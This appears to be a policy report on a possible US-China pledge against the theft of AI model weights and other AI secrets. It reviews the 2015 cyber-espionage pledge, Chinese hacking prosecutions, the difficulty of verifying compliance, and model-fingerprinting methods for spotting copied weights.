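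MacCarthy and Schonander's caution comes partly from official talks in Geneva in May 2024. The United States sent technical experts, but China's delegation included political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion drifted towards politics and trade. The two governments have so far done roughly what the pair recommended. Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that he also expected the governments to exchange best practices for testing models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

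Sharing security practices suits accidents better than theft. If China learns from American experts how to keep an AI agent from damaging a power grid, both countries are safer. But American experts who explained how a developer guards its weights would be explaining it to a government that might try to steal them. The two countries could still share basic precautions that help against ordinary criminals, but both would hold back the details that matter for defending against a state.

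China objects to the accusations that come with the subject. On 8 September 2026, two weeks before Xi's visit, three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models by distillation, or training on their outputs. The agencies said the companies had probably acted with "Chinese government awareness". Lim and Kok report that China called the accusation "groundless". George Chen of The Asia Group, an advisory firm, told them that Beijing considers Washington's "zero sum" attitude to AI the main problem. Beijing also opposes measures that could keep it from catching up, and could see a pledge on AI secrets as another such measure.

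Khalid (2026), in *U.S.-China AI Security Talks Need Shared Rules Not Grievances*, warns that if the grievance sets the tone, the United States will get nothing it wants from the talks. If Washington presented a pledge as a remedy for Chinese theft, it would be asking Beijing to admit to something Beijing denies. Obama and Xi avoided this in 2015 by having both governments make the same promise without mentioning the past. They did so just a year after American prosecutors had charged five Chinese military hackers, which suggests that accusations make a pledge harder to negotiate but do not rule it out.

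### When the secret is also a weapon

The 2015 pledge distinguishes commercial theft from spying for national security, and model weights blur that distinction more than most trade secrets do. An intelligence agency has little security reason to steal a recipe for white pigment, but the same frontier model weights can be used to draft contracts for a law firm and to find weaknesses in an enemy's networks.

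Anthropic's Claude Mythos shows the problem. In April 2026 the company announced that the model had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities and would not be released publicly. Anthropic shared it with selected organisations, eventually about 150 in 15 countries, so they could repair their systems. None of them was Chinese, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access, as MacCarthy and Schonander recount. In June the US government ordered the company to restrict foreign access, and in July Mythos 5 was still limited to approved American users. Khalid cites a press report that the National Security Agency was meanwhile preparing Mythos for offensive cyber operations.

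A Chinese intelligence officer could reasonably regard those weights as part of a foreign arsenal, and finding out what a rival's weapons can do is ordinary espionage. If the officer copied them, Beijing could say it had acted for national security and cite Washington's own export order as evidence. If the ministry later gave the weights to a Chinese AI company, an accuser would have to show that officials had meant to help the company when they stole the weights, or at least when they supported the thief. American agencies could defend stealing a Chinese military model in the same way.

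One solution is to drop the intent requirement and forbid the theft of AI secrets for any purpose. That would make a breach much easier to define, but both governments would have to stop spying on a technology they expect their armed forces to depend on. Neither is likely to agree while it fears the other is ahead.

Negotiators could instead permit the spying but forbid governments to pass stolen weights to companies. This would resemble the American rule against spying for private firms and preserve some of the commercial protection that the 2015 pledge was supposed to give. However, a company could run the stolen weights on its own servers without outsiders noticing.

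They could also define the protected secrets by who holds them. A pledge might cover weights on a private developer's systems but not those on military and intelligence networks. An accuser would then need to prove only where the intruder broke in, not why. This is probably the clearest rule of the three, but Mythos would be its first test, since a private company holds the weights and a spy agency wants to use them. China would be reluctant to agree to protect such a model, and the United States would be very unlikely to sign a pledge that left it out.

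### Four possible drafts

A pledge on AI secrets could commit governments to a little or a lot. Each draft below includes the promises in the rows above it.

| Draft | What the government promises | Private intruders it affects |
|---|---|---|
| No theft by state bodies | Its agencies, armed forces and officials will not steal AI secrets | None directly |
| No tasking, funding or buying | It will not order or pay for such thefts, or buy what private thieves have taken | Contractors under orders and speculative contractors who want to sell to it |
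| Recipient clause | It will stop its companies from receiving or using stolen AI secrets | Companies, and anyone who steals in order to sell to them |
| Deadlines | It will act within a fixed time when another government names an intrusion from its territory | Any private intruder, including a criminal group |

A pledge that state bodies will not steal AI secrets requires a government only to control people it already commands. It would have to tell its agencies which secrets are off limits and discipline officers who disobey, but it would not need new police powers. Intelligence chiefs might still object, because stealing a rival's model is one way to find out whether the rival is close to a dangerous capability. The pledge is also easy to evade, because a ministry that wants a foreign model can hire a hacking firm and say that no state body touched the developer's network. The victim would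 then have to prove that officials had ordered the theft.

**A ban on tasking, funding or buying** closes the gap that hired hackers leave. It also settles the case of contractors who steal secrets unasked in the hope of selling them to a government, which the 2015 wording leaves in doubt. A single purchase would break the pledge, even if officials first heard of the theft afterwards. Ministries would have to ask their suppliers where data came from and keep records of the answers.

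Spy agencies would dislike a ban on paying thieves. They recruit insiders, and the ban would stop them from paying an engineer at a foreign AI company as well as a hacker. They may also buy data from brokers whose names they don't want to write down. An agency could also have an honest reason to buy stolen files, to learn what criminals have taken and warn the owner. The drafters could permit such a purchase if the government promptly informs the owner and makes no other use of the files.

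The ban could also push some stolen secrets towards worse buyers. A contractor who has already copied a model and can no longer sell it to a ministry may offer it to a criminal group instead. Over time, though, losing the richest customers should make it less attractive to steal secrets that no buyer has commissioned. The ban would probably reduce private theft more than any other promise governments could make about their own conduct.

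A recipient clause would require a government to act against its own companies when they receive or use stolen secrets, such as model weights. American and Chinese law already allow some of this, so the clause would mainly add a promise to enforce the law for the benefit of foreign developers. It would also avoid much of the trouble over national security, because it would apply whether the original thief was a spy, a rival or a criminal.

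Governments would find it much harder to sign a pledge that covered companies than one that covered only officials. Beijing could expect repeated demands to investigate its most successful AI companies, and each demand could frighten off their customers even if it was unjustified. American companies would have the same worry about demands from China, and no developer wants a rival's government to learn how it trains its models. The drafters would need to set a minimum standard of evidence and protect companies that had developed the same methods independently. They would also need a rule for model weights that a thief publishes online, which thousands of people might download without knowing where they came from.

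A pledge could set deadlines, which neither the 2015 commitments nor the UN norms do. A government might promise, for example, to acknowledge a notice within one day, have the hosting company preserve the server's records within three, and report what it has found within thirty. Deadlines would rarely prevent the first copy, but they could preserve the evidence. They would also cover thefts by extortionists, whom the other drafts largely miss because extortionists don't need a government or company to buy the files.

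Washington might refuse the pledge because it would have to answer a large number of notices about rented American servers. Beijing might not accept another government setting a timetable for its police. Both would hesitate to send a notice that revealed how they had detected the intrusion. And if the intruder worked for the government that received the notice, that government would probably meet the deadline but send only a denial.

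The incident channel that the two governments agreed on in September could carry these notices. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that such a mechanism requires both countries to admit they are vulnerable, but not to trust each other. He said named contacts and agreed categories of incident would help. Private companies have no part in the channel so far, although a developer would often be the first to discover a theft.

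The pledge would also require governments to answer a notice from a victim's government by a deadline. In 1999, after American planes mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. Under the pledge, missing the deadline would be a breach, which the victim's government could prove by publishing the notice and the date it was sent.

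## What happened after the 2015 pledge

Nobody knows how governments would behave under a new pledge, but the 2015 pledge has a record of more than eleven years. Known Chinese break-ins at foreign companies fell steeply around the time Obama and Xi announced it. Security researchers and officials still argue about what caused the fall and how long it lasted. Some suspect that the theft continued, with contractors and companies that the pledge does not bind replacing soldiers. This possibility matters to AI developers, who would gain little from a pledge that only changed who stole their secrets.

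### FireEye's count of break-ins

Much of the public evidence comes from *Redline Drawn* (2016), a report that the American security company FireEye published nine months after the pledge. FireEye studied 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or otherwise supporting the Chinese state's interests. From early 2013 to the middle of 2016, it counted 262 compromises, or cases where a group entered a victim's network from outside. American organisations suffered 182 of these. The other 80 affected organisations in 25 countries, including a privately held conglomerate in China.

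FireEye also charted how many compromises were active each month. Goldsmith (2016), in *U.S. Attribution of China’s Cyber-Theft Aids Xi’s Centralization and Anti-Corruption Efforts*, read the chart as showing a drop from 60 or 70 a month in 2014 to fewer than ten after the autumn of 2015. The decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. Activity dropped again just before Xi's visit in September 2015, and FireEye thought someone might have arranged that drop to avoid bad publicity during the trip.

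The break-ins continued. Between September 2015 and June 2016, 13 of the groups entered the networks of companies in the United States, Europe and Japan. In April and May 2016, three groups broke into four firms that make semiconductors or the chemicals used to produce them, although FireEye did not see any data leave. Another group spent months inside an American technology company's network, where it packaged files on navigation software, probably to steal them. The same intruders broke into a software company in 2012, 2014 and 2016. In 2016 they looked at files from a navigation project but did not copy them.

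Few of these incidents clearly breached the pledge. An intruder who is collecting passwords has not yet stolen a trade secret, and navigation technology is useful to both missile designers and carmakers. FireEye admitted that it could not always distinguish economic from military espionage without knowing who eventually used the data.

The study has other limits. FireEye drew its figures from its own customers and investigations, so the count would fall if the groups moved to smaller companies that did not buy its services. Intruders often go unnoticed for months, so some break-ins from early 2016 had probably not been discovered by June. The monthly chart includes every compromise still under way, so its totals would also fall if victims had learned to expel intruders sooner.

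These problems probably exaggerate the fall but are unlikely to account for all of it. Late discovery cannot explain a decline that was already visible in 2014. CrowdStrike, a competitor of FireEye with different customers, also saw Chinese attacks drop by more than 90 percent in the months after the pledge, according to conference remarks by its co-founder Dmitri Alperovitch, reported by The Washington Times (2018). Most of the decline FireEye recorded, however, came before the pledge.

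FireEye did not separate private intruders from state ones, which is the most important gap for this report. Its analysts believed the 72 groups included military and government units, contractors, patriotic hackers and criminals, and they doubted that Beijing directed or supported all of them to the same degree. They identified groups as Chinese from clues such as the language settings in malicious software and the hours the intruders worked. Such clues can point to a country, but they rarely show who ordered or paid for the work.

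### Why the break-ins fell

The decline began in mid-2014, so the 2015 pledge cannot have started it. The American charges against five Chinese military hackers, announced in May 2014, fit that date much better. The security company Mandiant had already embarrassed the Chinese army in February 2013 by tracing years of corporate theft to its Unit 61398, to which the five officers belonged. Edward Snowden's leaks about American spying then drew attention away from China. FireEye, which bought Mandiant at the end of 2013, thought that Beijing had taken the charges much more seriously than American sceptics had.

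The threat of sanctions came too late to have started the decline, though it may explain the drop just before the summit. Obama signed the executive order on sanctions in April 2015, and by September the press was reporting that his government might use it against China. A week before Xi arrived, Obama told American business leaders that he was preparing measures to show China that this was not a matter of "being mildly upset".

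Xi also had his own reasons to rein in the army's hackers. In The Strategist in April 2018, the China analyst Elsa Kania suggested that some military units had been hacking for companies on the side, and that Xi's anti-corruption campaign had since targeted the practice. Senior leaders may not have known how much of this went on or how easily outsiders could detect it. In December 2015 the PLA began merging most of its cyber units into a new Strategic Support Force. Kania thought the force's commanders wanted to prepare for war with a capable enemy and had less use for commercial theft. The merger came after most of the decline, so it better explains why the army stayed away from companies than why it began to withdraw.

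Goldsmith had been sceptical of the pledge, and FireEye's figures led him to a theory that combines several of these causes. He noted that the costs the United States had imposed or threatened were not very large. In his theory, the United States had shown Xi what parts of his own government were doing by exposing the hackers, and this helped Xi centralise control and punish corruption. Goldsmith called this cooperation more than coercion. John Carlin, the Justice Department's head of national security, had similarly observed in December 2015 that, before the charges, not everyone in the Chinese government may have known what everyone else was doing.

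If Goldsmith is right, the episode is only partly encouraging. Beijing apparently stopped many soldiers from selling stolen designs for their own profit, a motive they shared with private intruders. But it could do so by giving orders and disciplining officers. It does not command freelancers in the same way, and it may not have the same political interest in stopping them.

The pledge may still have helped keep the number of break-ins low after it had fallen. Christopher Painter, formerly the State Department's top cyber official, said that the pledge had affected China's behaviour and created a "measurable expectation" (Mitchell, 2018, *State Dept. 'monitoring China's adherence' to '15 agreement on espionage*). He also said that it had taken two years of pressure to get China to negotiate. The pledge was therefore partly a product of the charges and the threat of sanctions, and nobody can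 separate its effect from theirs with much confidence. Most likely, exposure and Xi's own reforms began the decline, and the threat of sanctions and the pledge deepened it and made it last somewhat longer.

### Whether China broke the pledge

In October 2017, American and Chinese officials met for a new law enforcement and cybersecurity dialogue and agreed to continue implementing the 2015 consensus. But in March 2018, the Office of the US Trade Representative found that China was continuing a policy, more than a decade old, of breaking into American companies' networks to obtain trade secrets. The finding came from an investigation under Section 301, an American trade law that allows the government to respond to unfair foreign practices with tariffs.

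Most of the evidence in that report predated the pledge, including the thefts from the solar manufacturer SolarWorld and the nuclear company Westinghouse. In another early example, from 2012, the state oil company CNOOC asked Chinese military intelligence for information about American oil and gas companies to use in negotiations. According to Mitchell, the only specific example from after 2015 was the prosecution of employees of Boyusec, a Chinese security firm. Painter doubted that this was enough. He said it would be "a real concern" if the government could show that the Chinese state had acted, and not merely people "associated" with it.

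Kania came to a similar view in The Strategist's *Careful what you wish for* (2018). She found fairly little public evidence of Chinese intrusions since 2015 that blatantly broke the pledge's terms. Many of the known targets were defence companies or makers of technology with military uses, and Beijing could justify spying on them on security grounds. Washington had also broken into foreign companies, including Huawei and the Brazilian oil company Petrobras, though it denied doing so to help American competitors. Still, Kania described China's compliance as incomplete at best, and she noted the trade office's warning that public information covers only a fraction of what happens.

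American accusations became more direct that autumn. On 8 November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency who had been President Trump's cybersecurity coordinator, said China was "well beyond the bounds" of the agreement. He credited the deal with "a marked impact" but said China's behaviour had eroded over the previous year. Alperovitch said on the same panel that the Chinese hackers were back and going after law firms, insurers, manufacturers and biotechnology companies.

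In an update later that month, the trade office accused China of a state-backed campaign of increasingly intense and sophisticated attacks on American companies, according to IndustryWeek's *US Accuses China of Continuing IP Theft*. A Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman replied that American officials should read a white paper in which the Chinese government had described how it "firmly protects" intellectual property.

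In December 2018 the Justice Department charged two employees of a Chinese technology company, Huaying Haitai, with hacking for the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. It said they had belonged to a hacking group, APT10, which had broken into companies that run other firms' computer systems to reach those firms' data. Rod Rosenstein, the deputy attorney general, said the alleged conduct violated China's 2015 pledge. China's Foreign Ministry called the accusations slanderous. The two men have not stood trial.

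Joyce and the sceptics disagree less than they seem to. Joyce had access to secret intelligence and was describing a deterioration over about a year, while Kania and Painter were judging the public record several months earlier. His admission that the deal had worked for a time makes him more credible, since an official who only wanted to discredit China would have had little reason to say so. China probably returned to commercial theft by 2018, but the public case for a breach still rests on officials' statements and untested charges.

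More recent American statements are broader and less useful for judging the pledge. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022), written for Congress, accused China of stealing intellectual property "at industrial scale", but that judgment covered the whole previous decade. In April 2026 Brett Leatherman, head of the FBI's Cyber Division, referred to the "many contractors the Chinese government uses to obscure its hand" in cyber operations. American officials used to talk mainly about Chinese soldiers. This change in emphasis might suggest that the theft had moved into private hands, but individual cases are better evidence of whether it did.

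### The arrests of 2015

In October 2015, the Washington Post reported that Chinese police had arrested a handful of hackers a week or two before Xi's visit, at the American government's request. American officials had identified the suspects and believed they had stolen commercial secrets to sell or pass on to Chinese state-run companies. The arrests were an unusual concession by the Chinese government, which denied any part in such theft.

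Their value as evidence is limited because the account came from unnamed officials, and neither government published the suspects' names or announced a trial. That December, the Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported on a separate case, the theft of personnel records on more than 21 million people from the US government's Office of Personnel Management. It said Chinese investigators had concluded that the theft was a criminal case, not the state-sponsored attack that American officials suspected. The investigators may have been right, but outsiders could not check.

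The arrests show that Beijing would act against individual hackers when it badly wanted something else, in this case a successful state visit without sanctions. Washington tried the same approach two years later without success.

### Boyusec

In September 2017 a grand jury in Pittsburgh charged three Chinese nationals who worked for Boyusec in Guangzhou. Prosecutors alleged that they had stolen confidential information from Moody's Analytics, the German manufacturer Siemens, and Trimble, an American maker of satellite-navigation equipment. The alleged conduct ran from 2011 to May 2017, so part of it took place after the pledge.

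The Justice Department kept the charges sealed until the end of November. In the meantime, it asked the Chinese government to help stop Boyusec's activities, the kind of request the 2015 commitments were designed for. A department spokesperson said it received "no meaningful response", according to Goldsmith and Williams. The three defendants have never come to trial, so the charges remain unproven.

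Security researchers had already connected Boyusec to the Ministry of State Security, and the prosecutors wrote that the company "purported to be" a security firm. But the prosecutors did not charge any official or accuse the Chinese state of ordering the thefts. They said the three defendants had acted for commercial advantage and private gain. On those facts, Boyusec could have been a contractor following state orders, a contractor stealing in the hope that the state would buy what it took, or a company stealing for its own profit.

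Beijing may have stayed silent to protect the ministry's supplier, because it thought the American evidence was thin, or because it saw no benefit in cooperating with an administration that had begun to investigate China's trade practices. The failed request put Beijing on notice about the firm, and an American official could cite it if Boyusec's staff were caught again, but it doesn't prove that Beijing knowingly supported the thefts.

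### i-Soon and the freelancers

The best-documented speculative contractor is Anxun Information Technology, better known as i-Soon. In March 2025 the Justice Department announced charges against eight of its employees and two officers of the Ministry of Public Security, China's national police. According to the indictment, *United States of America v. Wu Haibo*, the company hacked email accounts, phones and websites from about 2016 to 2023. It had more than 100 employees at times and took in tens of millions of dollars in 2021.

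Prosecutors allege that i-Soon worked with at least 43 bureaus of the two security ministries, in at least 31 provinces and municipalities. The company charged between about $10,000 and $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into, and more if the customer wanted the contents analysed. The police sometimes chose the targets. At other times the company broke in on its own initiative and then looked for a bureau to buy what it had taken.

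One alleged episode shows how a speculative theft can turn into a commissioned one. The company's staff got into the email server of a large American religious organisation, gained access to about 200 inboxes, and offered to sell them to the two ministries. At least one of the agencies they approached became interested and began giving them directions.

The victims named in the i-Soon charges include dissidents, newspapers, religious groups, foreign ministries and American government agencies, not companies with trade secrets, so the case is not an example of economic espionage. The 2015 pledge does not cover political spying, and China could have commissioned all of these hacks without breaking it. But the case does show that there is a market for stolen data with dozens of official customers. A firm that can sell stolen emails to a police bureau could try to sell an AI developer's training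 notes in the same way.

The case against Yin Kecheng and Zhou Shuai, whom the Justice Department charged in Washington on the same day, more closely resembles commercial theft. The department alleges that they and others hacked for profit between August 2013 and December 2024. Their targets included technology companies, law firms, defence contractors and universities. They allegedly searched the data for anything they could sell and then found buyers, only some of whom had links to the Chinese government or armed forces. Zhou is said to have used i-Soon to sell some of what Yin stole.

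Prosecutors add that much of what such hackers steal does not interest the Chinese government, and that the hackers sell it to other buyers. A ban on government purchases would therefore close off only part of the market.

All twelve defendants were at large when the Justice Department announced the charges, and no court has tested the allegations. The allegations do not depend entirely on American investigators, because in February 2024 someone posted a large collection of i-Soon's internal files and chat messages online. Two i-Soon employees told the Associated Press that the company and the police were looking into the leak. After the charges, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington suggested that the accusations were a smear and asked for conclusions based on evidence instead of "groundless speculation".

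### Xu Zewei

Xu Zewei is one of the few accused Chinese hackers to appear in person in an American court. At the request of the United States, Italian police arrested him in Milan in July 2025 as he got off a plane from China, according to the Justice Department's *Chinese state-sponsored hacker arrested on U.S. warrant*. Italy extradited him on 25 April 2026, and he appeared in a Houston court on nine counts, including wire fraud and computer intrusion.

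The charges describe Xu, who worked for Shanghai Powerock Network, as a closely supervised contractor. In February 2020, as laboratories were starting to study the new coronavirus, he allegedly told an officer of the Shanghai State Security Bureau that he had broken into a Texas university. Three days later the officer allegedly told him which researchers' mailboxes to open, and Xu later confirmed that he had their contents. Prosecutors say he also took part in the Hafnium campaign, which exploited flaws in Microsoft's email servers. The FBI says the campaign affected more than 12,700 American organisations, according to the Justice Department's *Prolific Chinese state-sponsored contract hacker extradited from Italy*.

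Xu's lawyer argued in Italy that the police had the wrong man. If prosecutors can prove their account, the thefts will count as acts of the Chinese state under international law, because an intelligence officer chose the targets. But they would not clearly break the 2015 pledge, because a government facing an epidemic may want vaccine research for its hospitals as much as for its drug companies. Prosecutors do not have to prove which purpose the thefts served in order to convict Xu.

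### Did the theft move into private hands?

The displacement claim is plausible because, under the pledge, a government that wants both the secrets and a good reputation has a reason to use people it can disown. Goldsmith raised the possibility in 2016, when he wondered how Chinese groups would change along the country's "very fuzzy public-private sector line" to escape notice. Two years later, Kania made a similar suggestion in The Strategist, that the word "knowingly" in the pledge may have encouraged China to make its operations easier to deny.

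Nobody has published the figures needed to test the claim, which are counts of commercial thefts by private intruders and by state units for several years before and after September 2015. If the claim is right, thefts by private intruders should have risen as those by the army fell, most sharply for the business secrets that the pledge protects. Knowing whether the same people, tools or targets passed from military units to private companies would also help.

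FireEye's totals count against the simplest version of the claim. The 72 groups included contractors and criminals as well as soldiers. If contractors had replaced the army's thefts with an equal number of their own, total compromises would have stayed roughly level, but they fell by more than four-fifths. The new intruders could have been stealthier or belonged to groups that FireEye did not know about, but they would have had to hide a great deal of activity to account for the drop.

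Several private hackers in the known cases were already at work long before the pledge, which also makes it harder to argue that the pledge created the contractors.

| Case | When the activity allegedly began | Legal status |
|---|---|---|
| Two employees of Huaying Haitai | 2006 | Charged in 2018, not tried |
| Su Bin, a businessman | 2008 | Pleaded guilty in 2016 |
| Three employees of Boyusec | 2011 | Charged in 2017, not tried |
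| Yin Kecheng | 2013 | Charged in 2025, not tried |
| i-Soon | 2016, though its founders set it up in about 2010 | Staff charged in 2025, not tried |
| Xu Zewei | 2020 | Charged, extradited in 2026 |

Su Bin is the most important name in the table because he admitted what he had done. He ran an aviation business and worked with hackers in China to steal data on American military aircraft, including Boeing's C-17 transport plane. He told the court that he had hoped to make money from the data. American police already suspected him in 2014, a year before the pledge, so his partnership with the hackers could not have been an attempt to evade it.

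The prosecutions are a poor measure of how common contracting has become. American prosecutors brought their first charges against state hackers only in 2014, and they can name only the people their investigators identify. More contractors may appear in later indictments as much because intelligence about private firms has improved as because there are more firms.

Contractors also do much work that the pledge allows. If Chinese officials had hired i-Soon to get around a ban on commercial theft, they would not have needed to use it against dissidents and foreign ministries. Officials probably hire such firms for reasons that would have existed without the pledge, such as a shortage of skilled staff and the fact that any kind of spying is less embarrassing when they can deny it.

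Some commercial theft does not involve hacking. Frank (2026), in *Huawei convicted in US as Chinese tech giant emerges as Nvidia rival*, recounts the prosecutors' claim that a Huawei worker removed part of a testing robot from a T-Mobile laboratory so that colleagues could photograph and measure it. A security company's count of network intrusions does not include such thefts, so if companies had responded to the pledge by recruiting more insiders, FireEye's chart would have shown only an improvement.

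A more modest displacement claim is easier to defend: private intruders probably account for a larger share of Chinese commercial hacking than they did in 2013. Kania found that the Ministry of State Security took over much of the remaining economic espionage after the army withdrew, and the ministry appears to rely heavily on private firms. The main shift may therefore have been within the Chinese state, from the army to the ministry, with contractors gaining work as a result. This does not show that private intruders steal more than they used to, or that the pledge is the reason for their larger share.

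Theft also moved between countries. One of FireEye's groups broke into several American organisations until 2014 and then appeared to stop. It kept using compromised servers in the United States, apparently as a base for other operations, and between 2015 and March 2016 it broke into the networks of organisations in Taiwan, India and Japan. FireEye did not report whether the group worked for the army, for a ministry or for itself. Google, which bought the business in 2022, might still be able to settle part of the argument by using FireEye's records to sort the 72 groups by employer and publishing the monthly totals for each.

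## Whether compliance by commercial actors can be checked

FireEye's records might show how much private intruders stole before and after 2015, but not whether a government broke its promise. An accuser can show that only by connecting a particular theft to a particular government. When the thief works for a private firm, people who want to hide that connection hold most of the evidence for it.

### From a copied file to a proven breach

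If a ministry secretly paid a hacking firm to copy an AI developer's training notes for a local company, that would break a pledge worded like the 2015 one. Proving the breach would take four steps, and the case would fail if any one of them failed.

Checking compliance depends on the developer noticing the copying. A few pages of notes are hard to spot in a large company's network traffic, and Linwei Ding's uploads from Google went on for about a year. Model weights are harder to move unnoticed, but a patient intruder can send them out in small pieces over several weeks.

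Investigators have to identify the intruder, who may have worked through rented servers whose records are gone by the time police ask for them. The accuser also has to show that the government knew about the theft or helped with it, and the evidence for this is usually in the accused country. The accuser must also show that the purpose was commercial and not military.

In the Boyusec case, prosecutors named three suspects but did not accuse the Chinese state. Soo Song, the acting US attorney in Pittsburgh, said prosecutors "can't divine why they targeted these corporations in particular", according to The Wall Street Journal's *Three From China Indicted In Hacks*. Prosecutors alleged a financial motive, which was enough to charge the three with theft but not to show that China had broken the pledge.

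Some invented figures show how quickly the odds fall. Each chance in the table assumes that the steps above it have succeeded.

| Step | Chance of success | Share of breaches that get this far |
|---|---|---|
| The developer notices the copying | 0.5 | 50% |
| Investigators identify the intruder | 0.6 | 30% |
| Someone shows that a government knew or helped | 0.4 | 12% |
| Someone shows that the purpose was commercial | 0.5 | 6% |

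Multiplying the four chances gives 0.06, so accusers prove only 6% of breaches even though no single step is hopeless. Even if developers noticed every theft, the figure would rise only to 12%. Dropping the requirement of commercial purpose would have the same effect. If a pledge required governments to act on any theft from their territory, accusers would need only the first two steps, which together succeed 30% of the time. That figure could be higher, because the victim's government would need to trace the intruder only to a country and a server, not to an employer.

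### Why an absence of proven breaches says little

Suppose a government breaks its pledge ten times in a year, and accusers have a 6% chance of proving each breach. The chance that they prove none is 0.94 to the tenth power, or about 54%. If no breach is proven, an observer who began the year thinking that honesty and ten breaches were equally likely should end it only about 65% confident that the government was honest.

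A lack of proven breaches is stronger evidence against large-scale cheating than against small-scale cheating. With fifty breaches, the chance that none is proved falls below 5%. But these calculations treat breaches as independent, and in practice they tend to come to light together or not at all. One leaked archive, like i-Soon's, can expose years of work, while an agency with good security may hide all its thefts.

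Governments also keep some of their best evidence secret. If the US government published an intercepted message in which an official approved a payment to hackers, the official would learn that his messages were being read and stop sending them. In December 2014 the FBI blamed North Korea for a destructive attack on Sony Pictures, but said it could not share everything it knew without endangering its sources and methods. Some security researchers were not convinced that North Korea was responsible.

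Governments may also stay silent about another state's role in a theft for diplomatic reasons. SecurityInfoWatch's *U.S. charges 3 Chinese nationals with hacking corporate networks, stealing trade secrets* reports that Priscilla Moriuchi, a US intelligence veteran then at the security company Recorded Future, suggested the Justice Department had avoided blaming China directly in the Boyusec case so as not to anger Beijing.

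The public record probably understates what governments know, though outsiders can't tell by how much. Officials can also imply that their secret evidence is stronger than it is. This uncertainty makes the R Street Institute's worry about one-sided restraint harder to dismiss, since a government that keeps its promise may never find out whether the other side is keeping its own.

### Why limits on AI development are easier to check

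Researchers who study treaties on AI development have a practical advantage, because training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips. These chips take up space and use electricity, and inspectors can count them.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, explain how existing technology could be used to verify where AI chips are. Each country would declare the data centres that house its AI chips and keep a register of who owns them. Inspectors would visit, check a random sample of chips against the register and install cameras to make sure that nobody moved the chips. New chips would be easier to track because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones. Existing chips would be harder to track because there are already millions of them and no central register. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from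 the factory than search for secret data centres, because a state could probably hide those.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, starts from a similar inventory. Inspectors would check that the declared uses of large clusters follow the rules and that no large cluster has undeclared uses. The paper describes six largely independent ways to do this. One relies on security features built into chips, another on devices that intercept data passing between chips, and a third on sensors that measure quantities such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and ordinary intelligence work. Many of the technical tools do not exist yet, or nobody has tested them against a serious opponent.

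Baker and colleagues want inspection methods that work against states determined to hide violations, and Scher and Thiergart imagine governments spending billions of dollars on evasion. Scher and Thiergart also assume global political will comparable to the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, and they do not address enforcement. Governments have shown nothing like that political will over trade secrets, and neither inspection scheme would work without it.

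These methods don't transfer directly to theft. Baker and colleagues limit their study to activities that use thousands of chips for several months, while an intruder can copy a model with one laptop in an afternoon. Inspectors also have no stock of secrets they could count to see whether one had been stolen. A government can open its data centres to show that it is complying with limits on AI development, but it can't show that nobody on its territory is hacking a foreign company.

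The RAND paper also explicitly excludes the "general cybersecurity of AI companies", but it suggests that whistleblowers could reveal whether most of a company's employees follow security rules that affect their daily work. That would help establish whether a developer guards its weights properly, but not whether someone has stolen them.

Verifying how AI is developed could still expose some stolen models as a by-product. Baker and colleagues want inspectors to be able to establish, without learning the owner's secrets, which models a large cluster has trained or run. With the same access, inspectors might compare those models with one that a foreign developer had reported stolen. A thief could avoid the check by using a small cluster, but then could not serve millions of customers.

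### What outsiders can observe

Outsiders rarely see the theft itself, but they can see some of what a government does afterwards. The easiest thing to measure is how quickly it acts when another government names an intruder, because the dates of the notice and the reply are on record and can be checked without secret intelligence.

When a firm accused of hacking shuts down, it may be hard to tell whether its government closed it. Boyusec disbanded in November 2017, the month after Washington asked Beijing for help against it, according to Fox Business' *Chinese Firm Behind Alleged Hacking Was Disbanded This Month*. Chinese officials might have closed it quietly, or its owners might have disbanded it to avoid attention. A spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry said he was not aware of the situation. If Beijing had closed the firm, it could have improved its record by saying so.

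Prosecutions are more informative, particularly when the victim is foreign and the accused has influential friends at home. A public trial produces names, charges and a sentence that other governments can check. The unannounced arrests of 2015 produced none of these. But a government can prosecute a few expendable freelancers while protecting the firms that supply its own agencies. Observers should compare the number of cases with the number of requests, and look at which suspects the police leave alone.

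It is much harder to check whether agencies buy stolen data. The best public evidence comes from the i-Soon case. Baker and colleagues note that how well whistleblower programmes work depends on how many accomplices a violation needs and how loyal they are. Hundreds of people have to know about a market on i-Soon's scale, so a leak was always likely. But if one intelligence agency bought one set of model weights, perhaps only half a dozen people would know.

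A company may also release a model that it built from another developer's stolen weights. The copied weights may still be recognisable, and anyone who can compare the two models can look for them.

### How model fingerprinting works

Model fingerprinting identifies a model by features it already has, unlike a watermark, which the developer adds deliberately. Fingerprinting is possible because training starts from random weights and leaves traces of them, so two developers who use the same data and design still end up with different weights. If a thief copies a finished model and trains it further, the copy keeps many of the original's patterns.

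In *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025), Yoon, Chun and colleagues, publishing as HonestAGI, describe a simple way to compare language models. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each containing four tables of numbers that control which words the model relates to one another. They calculate each table's standard deviation, a measure of how widely its numbers are spread, which gives four sequences with one value per layer. They then put the sequences on a common scale and calculate how closely each one rises and falls with its counterpart in another model. A correlation of 1 means the patterns are identical, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

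Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, compare the numbers more directly. A model stores a list of *n* numbers for every word or word fragment it recognises. They find the rotation that best lines up one model's lists with the other's. This rotation should be random if the models are unrelated, but close to no rotation, or to a reordering of the *n* positions, if one model comes from the other. A thief might reorder the positions to disguise the copy.

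A score *c* measures how close the rotation is to such a reordering, and a perfect match scores *n*. Zhang and Goldstein estimate the chance that unrelated models would score at least *c* as

p = n! × e^(−c²/2)

The term n! is the number of possible reorderings, and it stops the test from finding a match just because it tried so many.

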